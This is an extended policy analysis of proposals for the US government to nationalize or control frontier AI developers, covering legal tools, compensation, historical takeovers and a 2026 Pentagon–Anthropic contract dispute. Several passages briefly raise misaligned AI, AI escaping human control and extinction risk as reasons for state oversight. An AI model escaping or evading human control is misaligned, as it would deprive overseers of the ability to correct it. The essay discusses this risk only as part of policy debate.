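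Defenders of Anthropic can answer that the Pentagon knew about the company's limits on military use when it became a customer. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the company has kept the same two limits since it entered the defense market. Defenders can also argue that "lawful" is a weak standard for a new technology, because legislators have not yet considered most of its uses, and a supplier's refusal may be the only check for a while. The reply is that Congress and the courts should provide the check, and that a vendor's principles are a poor substitute for a statute because the vendor can drop them when it needs the revenue.

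Even if the Pentagon is right, it needs only a reliable supply of models for military work, which it could get by writing better contracts, keeping several suppliers or training its own model. The argument does not justify directing a company's consumer products or sharing in its profits.

### Companies that cannot stop alone

A developer that wants to slow down for safety may be unable to do so without losing its lead. Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If tests on its newest model give worrying results, it can pause for about two months before the American competitor overtakes it. An authority in charge of both American companies could pause them for about six months before the Chinese company overtook them. Aschenbrenner called this spending some of the lead, and thought that companies with ordinary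 commercial incentives would struggle to coordinate such a pause.

Charles Jennings, who once ran an AI company, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in a 2023 Politico essay, republished by Portside as *There’s Only One Way To Control AI*. Nine years earlier, a face-recognition system in his lab had searched 14,000 photographs for a match to a colleague's young son and ranked the boy's father third. Nobody had trained it to recognize family likeness, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm couldn't explain the result. Jennings concluded that AI systems would keep surprising their makers, and that Congress could not write rules quickly enough for machines that nobody understood.

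Jennings proposed a "Humane AI Commission" to take over the most advanced models, which he compared to nuclear reactors. He rejected a pause because he thought China would benefit most, and he thought leaving AI to the market was like President Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. He also rejected approval schemes modeled on the Food and Drug Administration because they would burden small companies, but by June 2026 he supported one. Ufberg reports in *What AI nationalization could really look like* that Jennings now wants experts to review the most powerful models before release, while private companies continue to build and own them.

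The case for taking over companies on safety grounds depends on AI developing quickly. Aschenbrenner conceded that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, because officials would then have time to run careful evaluations and set standards. He wanted a government project because he expected the situation to change every week.

New owners would inherit the unsolved alignment problems. One reader of the forum post *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* observed that a misaligned AI under democratic government is "still quite bad". Jennings's lab had complete access to its own system and still couldn't explain it, and a commission would be no better able to do so.

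A national project would also end competition only within one country. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a successful national project would probably have to absorb friendly projects and block hostile ones, a far larger task than buying a few firms in California.

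Supporters can fairly argue that a six-month pause would help the people working on the technical problem, but a rule that bound every American developer at once would provide the same pause, whoever owned the companies. State control has an advantage over such a rule only if officials must make decisions too quickly or too secretly for a regulator, or if the companies would evade the rule. Security may be one such case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges that companies are less secure than states and lack adequate safeguards against misuse, but also warns that other countries could see a purely national project as a threat.

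### Decisions that affect everyone

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the public to take over the AI companies whether or not their technology performs as advertised. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 essay in the newsletter Forever Wars, he argued that if AI is as vital to national security as the industry's executives claim, it is too important to leave with a handful of billionaires.

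Ackerman returned to the subject in October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. By then Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman didn't ask his readers to believe this estimate. He wrote that outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies were building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud, and he regarded either as a reason not to trust their owners. Many people took the column for a call to bail the companies out. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he answered that the owners should get nothing. He called the issue a question of sovereignty, meaning the people's power over the companies.

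One of Ackerman's examples is a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to cause any lesser harm. That is unfair, since any such law needs a threshold and Anthropic was asking Congress to set this one. But it is reasonable to object to a company writing the first draft of a rule that will limit it.

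Others base the public's claim on how AI was developed. Jennings cited seven decades of taxpayer-funded research. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that the models draw on humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth they generate must benefit humanity. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) supports his plan while leaving open whether predictions of mass unemployment are hype. The public's contribution to the models is a good reason for it to share in the money, but a weaker reason for it to have a say in when a model is released. A stronger reason for that say is that everyone bears the risk.

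But public control would in practice mean control by whichever administration held office. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* points out that somebody must decide which sources a government model relies on and which values it reflects, and that the answers could change after each election. Aschenbrenner's answer to this kind of worry was that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

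His reply works only if a takeover leaves those restraints in place, and Ackerman's plan might not. The plan relies on a president's emergency powers and, if the Supreme Court objects, allows for adding justices until the Court agrees. A president who could do that would face few restraints besides the next election.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders share the senator's worry about a few billionaires deciding humanity's future. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary, they prefer an "AI Public Option", in which public institutions develop and run their own models. People who distrusted the government's model could use a private one. However, private developers would still decide what to build and when to release it, so a public option would not resolve much of Ackerman's complaint.

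### If the companies cannot pay their way

In August 2026 Schneier and Nathan Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They doubt that the two companies will ever make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models perform much alike, which pushes prices down, and competitors a few months behind give their models away. Yet many people find the products useful, so a company can be valuable to the public even when it is worth very little to its shareholders.

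If the companies collapse, Schneier and Sanders would split them in two. The research side would become something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated rates. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. The new agencies would make their models open and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, a goal that Schneier and Sanders call fanciful.

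This argument would be stronger if the forecasts failed, because developers would probably earn enough to survive if AI did take over research and most office work. But a developer could go bankrupt even if progress is rapid. If competitors copy every advance within months, nearly all the gains may go to customers, and the developer could be unable to pay fixed costs such as the $417 billion of future leases in Anthropic's filing. Like AIG in 2008, a company in that condition could hardly refuse a takeover.

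In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ackerman treats both the AI boom and a possible bust as public liabilities, because the boom threatens jobs and a bust would threaten the whole economy. He also connects a bust to his argument about democracy. OpenAI's finance chief spoke in November 2025 of a government "backstop" for the company's infrastructure purchases. Ackerman expects the industry to cite national security when it needs a rescue, and he argues that the state should take control at that point.

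Readers of Schneier's blog replied that if the companies fail, someone will buy their assets, so taxpayers don't have to. That is probably true, but the most likely buyers are other large technology companies, which would leave fewer companies in control of the industry. A more serious problem is that if models lose their value within months, as Schneier and Sanders assume, a government that acquires a failed developer's weights will soon own an obsolete model. The staff are worth more than the weights, but the plan would cut their pay and invite the dissatisfied to leave.

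Schneier and Sanders could say that a public laboratory doesn't have to stay at the frontier, in which case it might be cheaper to start a new one with open models. The pay problem may have a simpler solution. Lockwood (2024) notes in *A critique of the call for public AI* that a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so a laboratory can belong to the government without its scientists joining the civil service.

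### The general case against

In June 2026 Adam Thierer set out the R Street Institute's reasons for opposing every form of nationalization. He predicted it would lead to less innovation, more favoritism, a weaker position against foreign competitors, and political pressure on what AI systems tell people. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

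Thierer draws his historical evidence mainly from Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn found the board so protective of existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. But the airlines were private companies, so the episode is as much a warning about licensing as about ownership. Thierer's description of thousands of entrepreneurs also fits the firms that build products on AI models better than the few that train the most capable models.

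U.S. Steel is better evidence for Thierer's view. He reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in the company, a single share that pays no dividend, to stop it from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that officials with the same influence over an AI developer could pressure it to change its models' outputs.

His essay does not discuss AI systems escaping human control, and the laws he prefers would take time to pass, so someone who expects superintelligence within two years will find little in it to change their mind. It is much more persuasive to people who want state ownership but expect AI to progress at an ordinary pace, because they have time to try taxes and regulation first.

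*Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports a related warning from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar. Sacks told conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency to worry more about a central government AI. He imagined one system that could rewrite history, watch citizens and make their benefits depend on approved behavior, and said that beating China would be no victory if America ended up with Chinese-style social credit. He blamed Senator Sanders's popularity on AI executives who had advertised the dangers of their products. On the same day, Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" that would give the public a stake in the AI companies.

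A passive shareholding would not create the system that Sacks fears. Officials could build much of that system through contracts with a compliant developer, without owning anything, and a single dominant company could also manipulate its users. The danger depends more on how many independent models people can choose from than on who holds the shares. This danger is therefore a stronger objection to merging all the developers into one state project than to buying part of one developer.

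### Where the reasons call for different policies

The five reasons support quite different instructions to whoever ends up in charge.

| Reason | Pace of development | Access to models | What the state would need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivalry | Fast enough to stay ahead of China | Secret weights, with military uses reserved for the state | Command over security and much of the research |
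| Sovereignty | No particular pace | Any lawful military use | Better contracts, several suppliers or its own model |
| Safety | Slower when tests give warning | Restricted until experts are satisfied | Power to stop every developer at once |
| Legitimacy | Whatever voters prefer | Terms that answer to the public | Votes or vetoes on major decisions |
| Market failure | Only what the public benefit justifies | Open to everyone | Ownership after a collapse |

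Rivalry with China and safety are the reasons that conflict most sharply, though the same people often cite both. Aschenbrenner himself describes a case in which measurements of the newest system look ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. An official who took over the company because of China would have good reason to continue, while one who took it over for safety would have good reason to stop. State control would not by itself settle which choice was right.

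They also disagree about secrecy. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want public laboratories to make their models open, which would give China access to what Aschenbrenner wants to keep secret. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) also starts from competition with China, but it recommends public cloud computing and model development, along with utility-style regulation of private companies, and does not propose taking over any of them.

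The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. Ackerman hopes a future government will use the same law to move the industry away from weapons and surveillance. If Congress strengthened the act for either purpose, a later president could use the new powers for the other.

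## Legal powers a government could use, and past takeovers

American law gives a president several quick ways to restrict an AI developer, demand information from it, or require it to fill government orders first. It gives the president no clear power to take the company from its owners in peacetime. Congress could create one, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners. Arguments about a takeover usually start with the Defense Production Act.

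### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the law people most often mention in connection with nationalizing AI. Congress passed it in September 1950 to direct industry during the Korean War. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with controls on wages, prices, labor disputes and consumer loans, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The act has contained no power to nationalize since then.

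The Defense Production Act's powers of compulsion are in Title I. The most familiar is the priority order, which a company must fill before its other customers' orders. Under such an order, Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial users if it were short of computing capacity. Rozenshtein notes that the government regularly uses priority orders for defense purchases, including software. Presidents have delegated the power to department heads, and under the Commerce Department's rules a company normally has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject an order, depending on the order's rating. It may refuse if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, but Commerce can override both grounds. Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The prison term would presumably be the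 stronger deterrent for a frontier developer, which could easily afford the fine.

Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. They have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose research Rozenshtein cites, so its limits are largely untested. One explicit limit is that before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs can't be met otherwise without seriously disrupting civilian supply.

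The government's legal position therefore depends on what it orders. It is strongest if officials want earlier access to a product the company already sells. If they want the same model without the company's usage restrictions, the government can argue that only the terms of sale have changed, while the company can argue that it has never offered such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government. An order to retrain the model would be the hardest to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the company could claim its training choices are protected speech. In a similar dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law. A developer that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which the court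 can do within days.

The allocation power suits computing better than models. Chips and data centers are physical and scarce, like aluminum in 1951, so a president could plausibly order a cloud company to move capacity from one developer to another. The scenario *AI 2027* has the president do this. The act also shields a supplier from damages when it breaks a private contract to obey an order, so the cloud company would have little reason to resist. A developer that rents its computing could then lose the means to train a new model.

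Other parts of the act are less coercive. Title VII allows the government to demand information, and it was the legal basis for the reporting duties in President Biden's 2023 order. It also provides for voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Officials could conceivably use such agreements to help developers coordinate a slowdown, if they could show that it served national defense. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies, but its funding is far too small to buy a developer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), purchases and subsidies totaling more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall require an act of Congress.

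As of December 5, 2026, most of these powers, including those in Title I, are due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extends them again. A stopgap funding law moved the act's expiry date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the president signed that law on September 2. Congress has usually extended the act, but it let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists four provisions that never expire, including the protection from damages and the section on voluntary agreements.

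A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031 and let the president use Title I's priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by mid-August. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the new condition limits them less than it may appear to. But a president would still have to declare an emergency before threatening a developer, and Congress and the courts could examine that declaration.

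### Export controls and emergency economic powers

Export controls are faster than the Defense Production Act and harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The Act has no expiry date and does not require an emergency. Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual rules on public comment and from most judicial review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

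The law also treats the release of technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, so a strict enough rule could force a developer to keep some of its own staff away from its models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it was rescinding the rule. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was also an export control. It is less clear whether a foreigner who only sends questions to a model is receiving an export, since the weights never leave the server.

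Export law doesn't cover purely domestic activity, so officials can't use it to choose what an American team trains or to make a company serve the military. It also generally excludes published material, so a license requirement comes too late once a developer has posted its weights for anyone to download.

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 against threats from abroad. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from outside the country. He can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, and the order takes effect as soon as he signs it. He could use this power to freeze a foreign investor's shares in a developer or cut off the developer's foreign customers. He can confiscate property only during armed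 hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack.

A government lawyer might argue that the statute applies to a whole company if it has even one foreign shareholder, because the statute covers "any interest". Courts would probably resist that argument. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the same statute. Rozenshtein connects that decision to the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to clearly authorize any power of vast economic importance that an official claims. Taking over a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would surely count as such a power. The doctrine is also an obstacle to broad readings of the Defense Production Act.

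### Procurement and secrecy

The government needs no special power to bargain as a customer. It can write its preferred terms into a contract, end the contract when it likes, and buy elsewhere. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. A developer can refuse those terms, but it would lose the sale.

Supply-chain exclusion is harsher. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026) identifies the two statutes that the Pentagon invoked against Anthropic in March 2026. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems, and section 4713 of Title 41 gives a similar power to agencies across the government. Congress wrote section 3252 for adversaries who might sabotage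 or subvert a system. An American company that openly refuses to allow certain uses does not fit that description well, and according to a Lawfare analysis, the designation went beyond what the statute authorizes.

The courts have split so far. A federal judge in California suspended the section 3252 designation on March 26, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief in a separate case over the section 4713 designation. That case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court declined on April 8 to suspend the designation, even though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In late August, a judge again ruled against the Pentagon's blacklist, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*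 (2026). An exclusion takes effect immediately and can harm the supplier for months before a final ruling. But it also removes the supplier from government work, so officials who want a developer's best model can only threaten exclusion.

Secrecy law gives the government little power over a private developer. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Weights that a company trained with its own money generally don't qualify, though a version built under a classified contract would. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the patent office to keep an invention secret for a year at a time, but only if someone has applied for a patent. Developers don't put their weights in patent applications.

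Unlike most privately created information, data about nuclear weapon design is legally secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone with no government connection. In 1979 the US government used this rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case about six months later, after another publication had printed similar material. Congress could write a comparable rule for model weights or training methods, but it would cover work that thousands of people do in ordinary commercial jobs, and developers would challenge it under the First Amendment.

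### What Congress could add

Congress has broad power over interstate commerce. It could require licenses for training runs, create a regulator with power to issue orders, or authorize the purchase of a company. The Cairo Review essay cites the phrase "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn as a sign of contingency planning.

Congress can also act quickly when enough members are frightened. In October 2008 it enacted the $700 billion financial rescue within two weeks of receiving the Treasury's proposal, after first voting it down. In 2024 it took seven weeks to pass a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or have it banned. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, and the president then repeatedly postponed enforcing it. The law is the closest recent example of Congress forcing a change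 of ownership on security grounds, but the Court relied heavily on a foreign adversary's access to Americans' data, which would not be a reason to force the sale of an American-owned AI developer.

### The steel seizure case

A president who tried to take over AI developers without authorization from Congress would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. On April 8, 1952, hours before a strike would have shut most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize them. The companies' presidents stayed on to run the mills for the government. The owners sued, and on June 2, after the government had held the mills for 55 days, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize them.

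Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power to issue such an order must come from a statute or from the Constitution itself. Truman had neither, and five years earlier Congress had considered allowing seizures in labor disputes and decided against it. Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential actions into three groups:

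- With authorization from Congress, the president's power is at its greatest.
- Where Congress has been silent, the answer is uncertain and may depend on events.
- Against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

A priority order for an existing AI model belongs in the group of actions Congress has authorized. An executive order seizing Anthropic would probably belong among those Congress opposes, since Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property and then let it expire. Government lawyers could reply that letting a power lapse doesn't forbid its use, and that courts defer more to presidents on foreign threats than on labor strikes. These arguments are respectable, but they would be a weak legal basis for the largest seizure in American history.

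One narrow seizure power survives in Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. It allows the president to order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and to take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them. Truman's lawyers admitted that they had not met its conditions. A general-purpose model that millions of civilians use would not meet them either, although a version built only for the military might.

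The remedy in the steel case would also work less well for AI. When Truman lost, the owners got their mills back intact. A government that held an AI developer for 55 days could copy its weights, code and research notes, and officials would keep what they had learned even if a court ordered the company returned. A government that mainly wants the technology might therefore get it even if courts later overturn the seizure.

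### Compensation and the price of a developer

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may not take private property for public use "without just compensation". The amendment still allows a takeover that Congress has authorized, and the government can pay afterward. The owners can sue for compensation, with interest, in the Court of Federal Claims.

The usual measure of compensation is market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, excluding any increase caused by the government's need for the property. Compensation covers intangible assets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property, and weights that a company keeps secret would very likely qualify. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) is even closer to the takeover of an AI developer. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and kept nearly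 all its staff. The Court held that the government owed money for the customers the business had lost as well as for the use of the building.

Regulating a company is much cheaper for a government than taking ownership of it. Courts weigh the size of the loss, the owners' reasonable expectations and the nature of the rule, and they rarely award compensation for a rule that merely lowers a company's value. A government can therefore usually impose security standards, or a veto over releases, without compensating the owners, which is a strong financial reason to prefer soft nationalization to ownership.

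Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion on February 27, 2026. That valuation is more than nine months old, and Anthropic has since filed to go public, so the table also gives the cost if the company is now worth two or three times as much. The middle column approximates what a court might award after a seizure. The last column adds an assumed 30% premium to persuade owners to sell.

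| Value of the company | Compensation for a seizure | Agreed purchase with a 30% premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $380 billion (February 2026) | $380 billion | $494 billion |
| Twice that | $760 billion | $988 billion |
| Three times that | $1.14 trillion | $1.48 trillion |

Even the lowest figure, $380 billion, is 12.5 times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act spending in fiscal year 2027. The government could borrow the money. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, it would pay about $15 billion a year in interest, which the Treasury could manage for something it considered vital to national survival. The government would also have to keep up the payments on the company's data-center leases, although the share price should already reflect them.

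The founders' Class F share in Anthropic would be unusually hard to value, because it carries votes but no claim on profits and nobody has ever traded it. A court would have to decide what voting control alone is worth, and estimates could range from almost nothing to a large part of the company's value.

The government could also be tempted to restrict a developer's sales shortly before buying it, in order to lower the price. When courts set compensation, they disregard any drop in value caused by the taking itself, but the owners would have to prove that the restriction was part of the plan to take the company.

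Buying the company would not guarantee that its researchers stayed. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, so the government couldn't make them work for it except through conscription. If the best of them left, taxpayers would have paid $380 billion for model weights that lose value every month and for leases on other companies' data centers.

### What earlier takeovers suggest

The United States has taken over important industries before, with mixed results. None of the cases below involved a thriving company whose owners fought the takeover. The steel mills come closest, and the government had to return them.

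| Takeover | Start | Legal basis | Duration | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Railroads | December 28, 1917 | Army Appropriations Act of 1916 | 26 months | Returned to their owners under tighter regulation; the government lost more than $1 billion |
| Atomic energy | Act signed August 1, 1946 | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Monopoly on reactors until 1954, on nuclear fuel until 1964 | Licensed private power industry; weapons stayed with the state |
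| AIG | September 16, 2008 | Federal Reserve Act, section 13(3) | A little over four years | Company survived; the government gained about $23 billion |
| General Motors | First loans December 2008, 61% stake July 2009 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008 and bankruptcy law | Five years | Company survived; the Treasury lost about $11 billion |

President Wilson took control of the railroads because competing lines could not clear wartime congestion on the routes to the Atlantic ports. Congress had already given him the power to do this in wartime. The government ran the railroads as one system, sharing tracks and cars between companies, but did not buy them. A law of March 1918 required it to pay each railroad a rent based on its average operating income over the previous three years, and to return the lines within 21 months of peace.

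A temporary lease like this would suit data centers, which stay in place and which officials could pool as they once pooled freight cars. The rent formula would not work for a developer, because average income over three years means little for a company that has grown enormously and mostly lost money. Returning the property would also be harder. The railroads had changed little by 1920, but after 26 months a developer's original weights would be worthless, and someone would have to decide who owned the models its staff had trained under government control. AI researchers can also join a competitor or move abroad, whereas railroad workers had few other places to do their jobs.

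The Atomic Energy Act went much further. It transferred the bomb program from the Army to a civilian commission and gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that made it. It also made nuclear weapons data secret from the moment it was created. Advocates of a national AI project often invoke this period, but the government had paid for the Manhattan Project and already controlled nearly everything the program needed, so it did not have to buy out a successful private industry. The commission also depended on contractors, such as the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, and General Electric, which ran the Hanford plutonium works.

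That use of contractors is probably the most useful lesson for a business that depends on its staff. The monopoly on materials is harder to copy. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce and fairly easy to count, whereas model weights fit on a few storage drives. Computing hardware is a closer equivalent to those materials. Secrecy also delayed other countries less than its supporters had hoped. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, helped by designs that spies had passed on before the act existed. Britain, which the act cut off from American research, built its own bomb by 1952.

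The Federal Reserve initially lent AIG $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80%. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge found that the Fed had no legal authority to demand the shares. The judge awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless. An appeals court threw out the finding in 2017 because the shareholder had no right to bring the claim. A government could likewise acquire a failing AI developer for very little, but the Fed couldn't repeat the AIG deal, because since 2010 it has been allowed to make emergency loans only through programs open to many borrowers. Rescuing a single developer would therefore probably require Congress to provide the money.

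AIG also had trouble keeping the employees who understood its riskiest trades. In March 2009 it paid them about $165 million in retention bonuses. The public was furious, and within days the House voted to tax such bonuses at 90%, though the Senate never passed the bill. A government that owned an AI developer would have to justify its top researchers' pay to voters or lose those researchers.

The General Motors rescue relied on bankruptcy. The company filed on June 1, 2009, and 40 days later a new company, majority-owned by the Treasury, bought the plants and brands it wanted and left most of the old debts behind. In a similar bankruptcy of an AI developer, the buyer could take the weights, the code and the useful data-center leases and abandon the rest, which would matter a great deal if the developer had hundreds of billions of dollars in lease commitments. However, the developer could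 lose researchers before the sale closed, because competitors could offer them jobs as soon as it filed.

The Treasury had forced out GM's chief executive before the bankruptcy. Once it owned most of the shares, it deliberately stayed out of everyday business decisions, began selling the following year, and had sold everything by December 2013. This suited a carmaker that the government wanted to return to private hands. A government that took over an AI developer because it feared superintelligence would want close control of research and releases, so it would have to make most of the kinds of decisions that the Treasury left to GM.

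## Government direction of private developers in the United States in 2026

In 2026 the US government cut Anthropic off from military work, forced two of the company's models offline, and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch. Congress had not passed a law specifically for frontier models, so officials relied on procurement rules, export controls, informal requests and voluntary pledges. They gained far more influence over when companies release models than over anything else the companies do.

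### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a national security version with looser terms than ordinary customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

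The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

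Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

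Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Yet he also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. In *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the law firm Wiley found this hard to reconcile with the ban.

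Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, which, if it had worked, would have given him Claude without Anthropic's limits. Excluding Anthropic left the company in charge of Claude's permitted uses and deprived the Pentagon of a product it valued, but it may have increased the Pentagon's influence over other suppliers. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government punished Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

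The Pentagon had adopted a general policy on contract terms, and Anthropic would not sign. Neither a forecast of superintelligence nor a new capability played a visible part in the dispute. Michael did cite one incident in the memorandum justifying the designation, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports connected the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that it made him doubt whether Anthropic would leave its software running. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

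### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because they rested on separate statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the narrower statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

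Lin relied heavily on the government's own conduct. The government's entire rationale was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Michael assumed in it that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, but the government later backed away from that claim. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using the model, so the company's two limits were only contractual promises. Right after the designation, the Pentagon kept negotiating and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". Lin also pointed out that a company can hardly be both a threat to national security and so essential that the Defense Production Act should apply to it.

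On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the broader statute, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, because in its view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI policy.

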